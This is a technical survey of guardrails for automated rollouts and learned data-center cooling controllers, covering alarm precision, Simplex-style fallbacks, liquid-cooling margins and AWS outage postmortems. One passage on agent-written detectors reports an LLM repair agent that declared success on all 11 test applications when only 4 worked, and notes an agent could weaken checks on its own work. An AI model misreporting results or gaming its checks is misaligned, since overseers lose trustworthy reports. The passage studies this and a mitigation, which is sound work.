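Suppose 50 machines crash within a day of both a network update and a disk update, and each update has 4 vetoes. Forty of the machines crash within an hour of the network update, but only 10 within an hour of the disk update. The network update is the main suspect because it scores 31.7 and the disk update scores 18.4.

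In its published configuration, Gandalf also rules out a suspected component unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received it in the relevant period. It gradually reduces the scores of older rollouts, because a familiar fault may have a new cause. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to justify stopping the rollout.

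One part of the system examines the hour before and after each update and decides within about five minutes. A slower part covers 30 days and takes about three hours. It matters for cases such as crashes that began a day after a network update was installed, while many other updates were in progress.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf had a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 100% for software on the machines that host customers. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of harmful changes the system catches. For the services that manage those machines, the figures are 94.9% and 99.8%.

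The recall figures are less impressive than they look. The 100% means that no bad rollout caused a *high-impact* outage, so smaller misses don't count. For the management services, Li and colleagues report 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and 2 missed failures. The system therefore caught 37 of 39 harmful rollouts, a recall of about 95%, which is still a good result. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all 1,200 or so deployments that were not missed failures. A system that never raised an alarm would score about 97% by that measure.

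One of the two misses came from incomplete logs, and the other from a component that reported only a generic timeout. Gandalf could also attribute a fault to the wrong update. In one case, an update deleted a folder without causing any immediate fault, and Gandalf flagged a later update that needed the folder. In another case, a team was sure an alarm was irrelevant and had the stop overridden. Gandalf stopped the same rollout again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found a real defect.

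Gandalf later became part of a wider suite of tools, according to Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps introducing Gandalf*. Meta has applied similar ideas before release. It tests proposed changes with recorded customer requests, and some of the resulting calls reach production services. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that stop a test when those services become unhealthy. If the error records identify the caller, the monitor can stop only the test at fault. Otherwise it can detect only that a shared service is unhealthy, and one disturbance can stop several tests that did not cause it. About 81% of the monitors' stops were of this less precise kind.

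Even a precise alarm comes too late for some faults. At Meta, a single malformed request could disable a server until someone restarted it, so Meta also sends some test traffic to a small designated group of servers to limit the damage before an alarm fires.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 changes a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 47.5 correct alarms and 99.5 false ones a day. Only about a third of the alarms are correct, even though the detector is good, because there are 199 harmless changes for every harmful one.

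The operator could add a second detector that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. The table shows the results of different ways to combine the two.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful changes caught, of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| Both must fire | 45.1 | 1 | 98% |
| Both must fire, but the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 45.1 | 19.9 | 69% |
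| Either may fire | 49.9 | 198 | 20% |

Requiring both signals removes almost all the false alarms but misses about two more harmful changes a day. The third row is probably more realistic, because detectors often share a data source or a bad baseline. Reading the same sensor twice filters out brief spikes but doesn't provide independent evidence.

Waiting for confirmation also takes time. Meta's test monitors require several bad readings in a row. From the first bad reading to the stop, the median delay was 62 seconds for alarms about a shared service's health and 121 seconds for errors traced to a particular test. In the earlier example of a fault that spreads to 100 servers a minute, the fault would reach 200 more servers during a two-minute wait, and 1,000 more if the second signal took ten minutes.

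A sensible compromise is to pause the rollout at the first signal and reverse it at the second. The pause stops the fault from spreading before the second signal, but servers that already have the fault stay faulty for longer than they would with an immediate reversal. This approach causes about 100 unnecessary pauses a day.

Whether to wait before rolling back depends on how much harm a false rollback does. If an alarm is right a third of the time, rolling back immediately is worthwhile when a correct rollback prevents more than about twice the harm that a false one causes. That condition is easy to meet while the old version is still running. Davidovič and Beyer note that a bad canary verdict usually just pauses or reverses a release, whereas an ordinary monitoring alarm may wake somebody at 4 a.m.

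False rollbacks still delay the releases queued behind them, leave more of the system partly updated, and take up engineers' time. Reversing an urgent security fix can be worse than leaving a minor defect in place. The right balance between false alarms and missed failures therefore differs between teams. Li and colleagues found that teams with few engineers wanted only true alarms, while teams running critical services would not accept a missed failure.

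People who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. KL and colleagues call a noisy check worse than no check at all. That claim is too strong for automatic rollbacks but fair for alarms a person has to read. Meta began to label each failed check as right or wrong, using evidence such as whether engineers released the same change again after a rollback. It also let engineers test a new rule against 30 days of past data, including known incidents. Most teams never changed the default rules, so improving the defaults helped more overall than working with individual teams to write better rules.

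Within a year, Meta's false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues don't define this rate. The operator in the example would get 269 false alarms a day if 2.7% of harmless changes set off an alarm, but only one or two if 2.7% of alarms are false. Two senior engineers checked the figure by classifying 500 failed checks, which suggests that it is the share of alarms that are false.

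### Alarm floods and silent sensors

Chemical plants and refineries had this problem long before cloud operators did. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard for such industries, about 150 alarms a day is acceptable for one operator and about 300 is the most that one can manage. The 147 alarms in the example are just within the acceptable level, but two thirds of them require no response, and under the standard every alarm should require one.

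An average alarm rate also does not show alarm floods, which ISA-18.2 defines as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In a data center, one failed database can produce far more than that, because every service that uses it raises its own alarm. Grouping alarms by probable cause, as Gandalf does, can turn hundreds of them into one.

If each alarm triggers an automatic action, many alarms at once can worsen a fault as well as confuse people. Twenty releases may all roll back because of a database fault that none of them caused, and the restarting servers then add load to the database. Health checks at AWS have removed healthy capacity in a similar way. A limit on simultaneous rollbacks is a useful guardrail. Above that limit, the system would pause all the releases and call a person.

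An alarm can also miss a failure when a sensor sends no data. A crashed server records no errors, so a rule that looks only for errors would pass it. By default, Kayenta excludes metrics without data from the score. If four of ten metrics are missing and the other six pass, the canary scores 100. The canary fails automatically only when at least half of the metrics are missing. Kayenta can also replace missing values with zeros, which is reasonable for counts of rare errors but dangerous if the server has stopped reporting.

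Missing data should therefore count as failure for any measurement that a healthy service always produces, such as the number of requests it has handled. Kayenta has a setting for this. A missing error count can simply mean that no errors occurred, so the operator needs a second measurement to show that the server is still reporting. But if missing data count as failure, a fault in the monitoring system would make every release fail at once. Pausing is usually better than rolling back in that case, because the missing data don't show which version is better.

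### User reports as a second signal

Google's reliability engineers have found anomaly detection difficult to use on production measurements because a statistically real anomaly doesn't always mean that users are suffering. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of a new feature whose effect on traffic patterns looks like a failure.

Google has built Detectr, which uses its Gemini model to look for outages in social media posts, support requests and forum discussions. It removes irrelevant posts, groups reports that seem to describe the same problem, discards weak groups and sends a structured report to the responsible team. People rarely make the effort to complain about a service that works, which filters out some of the noise. Teams in Google's cloud, advertising, YouTube and search businesses use Detectr, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has shortened the impact of outages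 by hundreds of hours in total.

Google uses Detectr mainly to find problems that other monitoring missed. This is the table's "either may fire" rule, which catches more failures but doesn't remove false alarms from the other detectors. Requiring user complaints before every rollback would remove many of those false alarms, but no rollback could start until customers had been affected. It would also fail for a canary with 1% of the traffic, where a bad change may harm too few people to produce a recognisable group of complaints. User reports are more useful late in a rollout, or for a fault that only people notice, such as search results that arrive quickly but make no sense.

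### Detectors that agents write

Engineers usually write a new detector after an incident that the old ones missed. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (October 2026) presented a language-model agent that does this itself. After repairing a fault, the agent writes instructions for the next repair and a short program that recognises the fault. One such program checks whether any service refers to a configuration file that doesn't exist. From then on, ordinary software runs the detector and calls the agent only if the detector fires repeatedly. The second check adds about 10 seconds.

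The agent can change what a detector looks for, but not its interface. Every detector receives a read-only description of the system and returns a list of findings, so it can't repair, restart or delete anything, and it always gives the same answer for the same data. Without a fixed interface, a faulty detector could control production systems. The system rejects a detector that doesn't compile or that refers to missing repair instructions. People can read each new version and reverse it.

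In tests on 30 incidents with familiar causes, the detectors found the right repair instructions with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.73. On 30 incidents with new causes, they suggested irrelevant instructions 30% of the time. A language model that searched the instructions itself did somewhat better, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.77, but took about eight minutes instead of 11 seconds. The agent usually recognised and discarded the wrong suggestions, so this accuracy is good enough to start an investigation, but it is too low to trigger a rollback without further evidence. Every test incident contained a real fault, so the results don't show how often the detectors would fire on a healthy system.

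A more basic problem is that an agent could weaken the detector that judges its own work. Li, Anderson and colleagues address this by having a different agent write health checks from a person's description of what the application should do. The repairing agent can't redefine these checks. In a test on 11 applications, an agent without the checks declared success every time, but only 4 applications worked, compared with all 11 when the checks were used.

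The two agents aren't fully separate, because they used the same model and may miss the same problems. A detector can also compile and still detect the wrong thing. Before an agent-written detector can stop releases, it should at least pass the test Meta offers for human-written rules, which replays 30 days of past data with known incidents and ordinary days.

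## Learned control of cooling plants, 2016 to 2026

Operators can test a software release by running it alongside the old version, but they can rarely test a learned cooling controller this way. All the servers in a hall usually depend on the same water, so when the controller changes the water temperature, it affects all of them. Engineers therefore rely mostly on guardrails that restrict the controller before it acts, and on a simpler controller that can take over.

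### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-center staff. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the staff checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a reported 40% reduction in cooling energy from that period.

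The staff learned from the system, for example that it can be better to spread the cooling load across more machines. But they found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

By August 2018 the system was directly controlling cooling in several data centers, in a five-minute loop like the one Luo and colleagues later used in commercial buildings. Cloud software read thousands of sensors and sent instructions to a local control system, which checked them before carrying them out.

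Direct control removed an important guardrail, a person's approval of every action. Keeping it would have been difficult because the system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day at each site. Google used eight automatic and manual mechanisms instead.

### Google's eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list all eight mechanisms but explain only some of them, so the second column of the table is partly inference.

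| Mechanism | Failure it covers |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which eliminates actions in which the AI has low confidence | Conditions that are rare in the training data, such as an extreme heat wave |
| Two-layer verification, first against the operators' list of limits and then by the local control system | A bad prediction, or a fault in the cloud software that produces a forbidden setting |
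| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A lost connection, which could leave old settings in force while the weather changes |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | A permitted action that has a harmful effect |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state when the AI breaks a constraint | A harmful effect that continues because nobody responds in time |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | A sudden jump in settings that disturbs the equipment |
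| Rules and heuristics as a backup | A plant left without a working controller when the AI is off |
| Human override at all times | A problem that only people know about, such as an unplanned repair |

The uncertainty estimate and the first verification are part of the AI system, so one software fault could disable both. The local check runs separately at the site and can reject a setting outside the permitted range. Monitoring and failover are there for settings that are within the range but wrong for the current heat load.

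Two of the mechanisms also conflict. A smooth transfer protects pumps and chillers from abrupt changes, but it leaves some of the AI's settings in place longer. If those settings are overheating servers, a slow transfer makes the damage worse. The right transfer speed depends on how fast the temperature is rising.

None of the eight mechanisms reliably protects against a faulty sensor. If a thermometer reads two degrees too low, the AI, the local check and the monitor may all accept water that is too warm. A second thermometer helps only if the guardrail reads it independently.

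Google restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings. The savings still rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google planned to widen the range later, so most of the improvement apparently didn't require giving the AI more freedom.

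The 30% figure is less certain than a result from a controlled experiment. Google compared the electricity used per unit of cooling with performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment could have affected the result. The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, and if its early values included months before direct control began, part of the rise came from those months dropping out. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the failover ran or how often staff used the override, so the post is better evidence of the savings than of how well the guardrails worked.

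### Keeping a future temperature within its limit

Software can easily enforce a limit on a setting, such as a chiller maximum of 11 °C, by never generating a higher value. Limits on future temperatures are harder to enforce because those temperatures also depend on the weather, the servers and the condition of the equipment. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested in two commercial buildings had to respect 59 limits on settings and 24 on future temperatures.

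For the second kind, the controller used ten neural networks with the same structure but different starting weights. For each possible action, the networks predicted the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes. The controller kept an action only if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and u is the limit. α sets the size of the safety margin, and Luo and colleagues used α = 1. The more the networks disagree, the further the average prediction must stay below the limit.

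Suppose chilled water must not exceed 7 °C, and the controller is considering four actions.

| Action | Average prediction | Standard deviation | With margin | Predicted power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 °C | 0.1 °C | 6.5 °C | 420 kW | Allowed |
| B | 6.7 °C | 0.2 °C | 6.9 °C | 400 kW | Chosen |
| C | 6.6 °C | 0.6 °C | 7.2 °C | 385 kW | Discarded |
| D | 7.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 7.2 °C | 370 kW | Discarded |

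Action C has a lower predicted temperature than B, but the controller discards it because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. Of the two remaining actions, B uses less power. The real controller also added a margin for uncertainty to its energy predictions. In about 5% of its decisions, it instead favoured promising actions for which the networks' predictions differed, to collect new data. These actions still had to pass the temperature test.

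If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an action exactly at the boundary would exceed the limit 16% of the time with α = 1 and 2.3% with α = 2. The real risk may be higher, because ten networks trained on the same data can all have the same error. Luo and colleagues had this problem because the old rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so early networks learned to make predictions that didn't depend on them. The networks' predictions for an action could be nearly identical just because none of them predicted that it would have any effect.

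The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as expected. They came to rely mainly on that test to decide whether to use a new model. They also trained the networks only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

Choosing the best of many actions adds another source of error. Warmer water often takes less energy to produce, so the permitted action that uses the least energy is likely to be close to the temperature limit. The action chosen from about 100,000 candidates is also more likely than average to be one whose temperature the model has underestimated. Accuracy measured on typical actions can therefore overstate accuracy on the chosen ones.

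Luo and colleagues did not guarantee that temperatures would stay within their limits, and the buildings could tolerate small violations. The learned controller met the limits most of the time, about as reliably as the rule-based one. Sometimes the limits were so tight that both controllers violated them.

In one building, the sensors in a chiller read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the main sensor used to check the limit. The learned controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a main reading of 45°F, the highest permitted value. This saved energy, but if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm. Someone has to calibrate the sensors, because the learned model can't be used to determine which is right.

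The building returned to its rule-based controller when no safe action remained, when a reading broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or when either the AI team or Trane, the building-management company, switched the AI off. Trane then had to switch the AI back on by hand. Some handovers had nothing to do with dangerous conditions. They happened because facility managers had never had to write down all their limits before, and some combinations of limits left no possible action.

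The engineers used fixed rules to decide when to turn chillers on and off, because the effects of that decision lasted much longer than 15 minutes. To protect the chillers, the controller could not turn them on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, it had to be confident that the others would provide enough cooling for that whole period. Neural networks handled the shorter-term settings.

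### Penalties and corrections instead of discarded actions

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves on one of Google's server floors. Every 30 seconds their software planned a series of future settings, carried out the first step and then planned again. In simplified form, each plan minimised

Σ q(x − x_target)² + Σ r(u − u_min)²

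Here x is a temperature or air pressure, u is a fan or valve setting, and q and r are weights. The first sum penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises heavy use of fans and water. The software had to keep every setting between a minimum and a maximum, and could change each one only by a limited amount per step.

The temperature had no such absolute limit. In principle, the software could accept a temperature slightly above the target if that saved enough energy. Frequent planning reduced the risk, because the software used new readings to correct earlier mistakes after 30 seconds. Operators using this method can also set the target well below the temperature that would damage servers.

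The limit on each step protects the equipment but can slow a recovery. If fans are running at 40% and their speed may change by at most 5 percentage points every 30 seconds, they need six minutes to reach 100%. That is acceptable in normal operation but could be too slow after a cooling failure, so the emergency controller should probably be allowed to change fan speed faster.

The same speed limit kept the first experiments safe. For three hours, the software made small random changes within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and learned how the floor responded. The resulting controller was cheaper to run than one trained on a week of old logs, which contained too little variation. This supports Luo and colleagues' finding about data from a rule-based controller.

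Another approach is to correct an unsafe action, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) do in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Their method finds the smallest change that brings the predicted result back to the limit. When only one limit is at stake, the corrected action is

a* = a − λg, where λ = max[0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g)]

The original action is a, the current temperature is c, and the limit is C. The vector g gives the predicted effect of each part of the action on the temperature.

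Suppose a room is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and the controller's proposed action would reduce fan speed by 10 percentage points and the valve opening by 5. Each point of fan reduction warms the room by 0.1 °C and each point of valve reduction by 0.2 °C, so the predicted temperature is 26 °C. The excess is 1 °C and g·g is 0.05, so λ is 20. The method takes 2 points off the fan reduction and 4 off the valve reduction. The fan reduction is then 8 points and the valve reduction 1 point, which brings the predicted temperature down to 25 °C.

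This correction is quick to compute and changes the original decision as little as possible. But the corrected action is exactly at the limit, so the operator needs to set the limit with some room for error. Dalal and colleagues avoided all violations during learning, but in simulations of objects moving inside a bounded space, which are very different from a chiller plant with 24 interacting limits. The formula also assumes that settings can vary smoothly, whereas a chiller is either on or off. For such equipment, discarding unsafe actions seems better.

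### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Control engineers have long used a related design called the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that may be unsafe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to methods for safely testing and updating complex controllers.

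This arrangement spares engineers from having to prove that the complex controller is safe. In the version that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, they verify the safe controller, the monitor's decision rule and the switch. These can be short programs, whereas a neural network may behave in ways nobody has checked. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can propose any action, but it keeps control of the equipment only while the monitor's conditions hold.

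The safe controller can be much less efficient than the learned one, since it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. In a cooling plant, it might run extra pumps and produce colder water than necessary, because wasting electricity for an hour is much less harmful than letting a data hall overheat.

The difficult part is switching early enough for the safe controller to work. A simple rule is to switch at or below

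T_switch = T_limit − r × (t_check + t_recover)

Here r is how fast the temperature could rise, t_check is the longest time between two checks, and t_recover is how long the safe controller needs to stop the rise. If a room with a limit of 27 °C can warm by 0.5 °C a minute, the monitor checks every minute, and recovery takes five minutes, control should switch to the safe controller at 24 °C.

Google's and Trane's designs resemble Simplex but are less strict, because they switched to ordinary rules only after the AI had broken a constraint, whereas a Simplex monitor should switch beforehand. The delay matters little if the constraint is set well below the temperature that causes harm. But the ordinary rules in Luo and colleagues' buildings sometimes broke the limits too, so although they were a familiar fallback, they were not proven to keep the plant within its limits.

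Designs also differ on when the complex controller may return. In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own version allows control to go back and uses the experience to retrain the neural network. That recovers the lost efficiency sooner, but repeated switching could be harmful in a plant where chillers must not restart for two hours. Trane's manual switch is slower but gives someone time to find the cause of the takeover.

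Proving the simple controller safe can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that advance proof with checks during operation. They prove that the overall design is safe even when both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands, and apply it in case studies of robots and F-16 aircraft. A data center using this method would need to predict reliably how its plant responds, including when a pump or chiller has failed, because the safety proof holds only if the plant behaves as predicted.

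### Why undoing a set point does not undo the heat

Restoring an old set point doesn't remove the heat that entered the water while the wrong one was in force. If all cooling stops, the water warms at a rate of

power / (mass × specific heat)

Suppose servers put 1 megawatt of heat into 10 cubic metres of water. The water has a mass of 10,000 kilograms, and warming one kilogram by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules. The temperature therefore rises by 0.024 °C a second, or about 1.4 °C a minute, so a margin of 10 °C lasts about seven minutes.

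Suppose a controller switches off the chillers by mistake, and an alarm triggers a rollback five minutes later, when the water is already about 7 °C warmer. If the chillers need another three minutes to restart, the total rise is 11.5 °C. The water exceeds its limit two minutes after the rollback begins, one minute before the chillers restart.

Returning to the old temperature takes much longer. During those eight minutes the water absorbed 480 megajoules of heat, and the servers are still adding 1 megawatt. Chillers that can remove 1.2 megawatts have 0.2 megawatts to spare, so they need 40 minutes to remove the stored heat. With 1.5 megawatts of capacity, they need 16 minutes. If the plant has no spare capacity, the water doesn't cool until somebody reduces the load.

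The recovery can also fail altogether. In the Sydney failures mentioned earlier, the hot water raised the pressure in the chillers' evaporators so much that the chillers shut down again within minutes, according to Cundall. Returning to the old set point did not help at that stage, and operators would have needed to reduce the heat from the servers or cool the water another way before they could use the chillers again.

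According to the switching formula, a monitor that checks every ten seconds needs to switch when about 4.5 °C of the margin is left, assuming the same three-minute recovery. A monitor that checks every five minutes would need to switch with 11.5 °C left, which is more than the whole margin. A controller that runs every five minutes can still save energy in this plant, but it shouldn't be the only protection against a failure.

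### Liquid-cooled AI racks and the five-minute cycle

Racks of AI servers leave even less time. NVIDIA puts the power per rack at over 135 kilowatts in today's largest facilities, compared with 20 kilowatts in older ones. At these power levels, liquid cools the chips by flowing through metal plates attached directly to them.

If the pumps keep running but nothing removes heat from the loop, the liquid in a 130-kilowatt rack's 200-litre cooling loop warms by about 9.3 °C a minute. The table compares this rack with the larger plant.

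| | 1 MW and 10 cubic metres | 130 kW and 200 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise without cooling | 1.4 °C a minute | 9.3 °C a minute |
| Time to warm by 10 °C | 7 minutes | 64 seconds |
| Readings in that time, with one every five minutes | One or two | Usually none |

For the rack, the controller has only about a 21% chance of taking a reading before the margin is gone. Even then, it may need up to a minute to choose an action. In the larger plant, it takes at least one reading in time, but if the fault begins just after the previous reading, only two minutes of the margin remain by the next reading.

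The 10 °C margin is realistic for one common type of AI rack. For NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the server maker QCT (2025) gives a maximum inlet temperature of 45 °C, a maximum return temperature of 65 °C and a flow of up to 130 litres a minute. Liquid entering at 35 °C is 10 °C below the inlet limit. At full flow, the 130 kilowatts of heat would warm the liquid by about 14 °C if it carried all of that heat away.

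The calculation assumes that the liquid is well mixed. But 200 litres take about 90 seconds to circulate at that flow, so the temperature at the rack would jump suddenly rather than rise steadily. The coolant for NVIDIA's newer Rubin systems is also one quarter propylene glycol, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. That mixture stores slightly less heat than water. One minute is an estimate, but neither correction would bring it close to five minutes.

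A stopped pump is worse than a loss of heat removal because the liquid outside the rack can no longer absorb the rack's heat. If 20 of the 200 litres are inside the rack, those 20 litres warm by 10 °C in about six seconds, not counting the heat that the metal absorbs.

Published measurements agree that liquid-cooled servers have little time after their coolant stops flowing, but few measurements cover the newest racks. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, with proposals due in December 2025, reports that liquid-cooled servers at full load automatically slowed down about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow. Air-cooled servers, by comparison, have thermal time constants of 5 to 10 minutes. The liquid-cooling tests used servers rated at up to 160 watts, while the planned research covers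 chips of up to 1,000 watts. ASHRAE also notes that nobody had published data on how fast the coolant's temperature can acceptably rise.

Ride-through time is the time between losing cooling and losing computing. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) says it is usually much shorter with liquid than with air, although a large immersion tank can extend it. NTT, an operator with more than 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled capacity, also says it has much less time to deal with a stoppage, according to DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*. Slides from the Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) still describe cooling failures as tolerable for minutes rather than seconds, which is reasonable for conventional halls but unsafe as a general rule for AI racks.

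The fast protection therefore has to be local, such as spare pumps that start automatically, battery power for the pumps, and servers that reduce their power when the flow falls. Halving the rack's power would double the time from 64 to 128 seconds. ASHRAE warns that many sites don't have battery power for their pumps and chillers, because air-cooled halls could usually wait for the generators.

As with air cooling, a learned controller that saves energy by raising the supply temperature leaves this protection less time to act. Raising the temperature from 30 °C to 40 °C cuts the time to reach 45 °C from 97 seconds to 32. NVIDIA's newer systems can run with liquid at 45 °C, but a rack with a 45 °C limit has no inlet margin at that temperature.

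A fixed maximum supply temperature of 45 °C would allow settings that are safe only while all the cooling equipment works. A better limit would depend on how long the backup takes to start. If spare pumps and cooling need 45 seconds, the liquid could warm by 7 °C in that time, so the controller shouldn't raise the supply above 38 °C. An operator could recalculate this limit whenever the rack's power changes or a spare pump is out of service.

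### Field results up to 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best recent evidence from a working data center. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn a high score over time. The offline version learns from existing records instead of experimenting on live equipment. Its main danger is overestimating the value of actions that rarely appear in those records.

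To reduce this danger, the training method penalises actions far from those in the records. It also uses a physical model of which cooling units affect which sensors, and checks that the model's predictions are consistent forwards and backwards in time. These measures may explain why Zhan and colleagues could learn from the kind of records that worked poorly for the two Google teams. Like Lazic and colleagues, they include temperature in the score as a penalty.

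The team ran the software for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. The operator first let it control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. After that worked, the operator let it control 6 and then all 11. This is close to a canary release, but the units share the same air, so the units the software doesn't control can compensate for its mistakes and hide them.

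The software cut the cooling units' energy use per unit of server energy by 14% to 21%, with no temperature violations. The table compares this result with the earlier field tests.

| Where | What the software controlled | Basis of comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centers, 2018 | Cooling systems | Performance before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| One Google server floor, 2018 | Fans and water valves | About a day of each new controller against a week of ordinary control | 6% to 9% of cost |
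| University campus | Chiller plant | Alternating days over three months | 9% |
| Mixed-use commercial building | Chiller plant | Alternating days over three months | 13% |
| Data center in China, 2024 | Fans and water valves | Periods with similar server loads | 14% to 21% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. In China, the cooling units used about 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers, so cutting the units' use by a fifth saves roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The software also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further. That can increase the chillers' electricity use, which the reported measure doesn't include.

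The season may also have affected the result. Zhan and colleagues found the highest savings, 20% and 21%, when they compared tests in late October and November with ordinary control in May. Week-long tests in September saved 16% in both rooms. Luo and colleagues made a better comparison by alternating controllers from day to day, so that both faced similar weather. They also excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects were still present. Their savings were smaller at high loads and in hot weather, when a plant has the least spare capacity to recover from a mistake.

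Running for 2,000 hours without a violation is encouraging but doesn't show that violations are rare enough. If violations happen independently at a constant rate, that result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with one about every 667 hours, or four weeks. Ruling out a rate above one a year would take about three years without a violation. Even then, rare failures such as a broken pump during a heat wave might not appear, so operators also need to test for them deliberately.

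Zhan and colleagues used a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to try methods that would not have been allowed in the commercial data center. Two competing learning methods used less energy there but let the room get too warm, so judging them on energy alone would have overstated their performance.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-center system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That seems slightly too strict, because Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers. The label makes little difference to the guardrails, since a wrong prediction from any method can overheat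 a hall.

Most of the control methods studied have not been tested in a real plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reviewed 28 studies of control methods for cooling and computing work, and found that 18 used only simulation and 5 tested their methods on physical hardware or in a working facility. These counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. Still, the review argues reasonably that field testing has lagged behind algorithm development, and that simplified assumptions about the load can make simulated results look too good.

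The experience in China suggests that the reliance on simulation is a harder gap to close than the review claims. The review rates it as one of the easiest, but the operator in China reasonably limited which units the software could control and how the team could test it, because a failed experiment would have overheated customers' servers.

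## Outages in which automation outran its guardrails, 2025 and 2026

Published trials of learned cooling controllers describe few failures, so they are weak evidence about how guardrails fail. Outages at large cloud operators are more informative because the operators often publish a timeline and identify the software at fault. AWS and Cloudflare did this for four outages between October 2025 and February 2026, all caused by ordinary software. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) connects a separate outage in December 2025 with Kiro, an AI coding assistant.

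### How AWS deleted the addresses of its own database

Many AWS services depend on the DynamoDB database. To connect to it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and software constantly updates the directory as they change.

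AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that share this work. The Planner writes plans that list the load balancers and how much traffic each should receive. The Enactor puts the latest plan into the directory. AWS runs three Enactors in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

On October 19, 2025, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region fell far behind. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that it had repeatedly failed to get the lock that lets only one Enactor make changes at a time. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The first Enactor then got the lock.

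| What happened | The guardrail at that step |
|---|---|
| The first Enactor replaced the new plan with its much older one | Stale: it had checked that its plan was the newer one, but only once, before the delay |
| The second Enactor's clean-up job deleted the older plan, which was now in force | Missing: the job considered a plan's age but not whether the plan was in use |
| DynamoDB's main name in the region lost all its addresses | Missing: nothing rejected a change that left a busy service with no addresses |
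| No Enactor could install another plan | Harmful: a record meant for rollbacks blocked every update |

The first check would have been safer if it had been part of the change itself. An instruction such as "replace plan 109 with plan 110, but only if 109 is still in force" fails harmlessly if another Enactor has already installed plan 145. The Enactors already confirmed their lock this way, but not the plan's age.

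The last row shows a guardrail making an outage worse. With each update, the Enactor also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could return to it quickly. The update and the save had to succeed together. Once the clean-up job had deleted the active plan, the Enactor had nothing to point to, and its code couldn't handle that. Every new update therefore failed, and engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

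The engineers had trouble finding the fault. A lookup of DynamoDB's name returned an answer with no addresses instead of an error. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms, and Howard said one pointed directly to the cause but got lost among the others. The engineers had practised for this kind of failure, but many of their tools needed a working Enactor.

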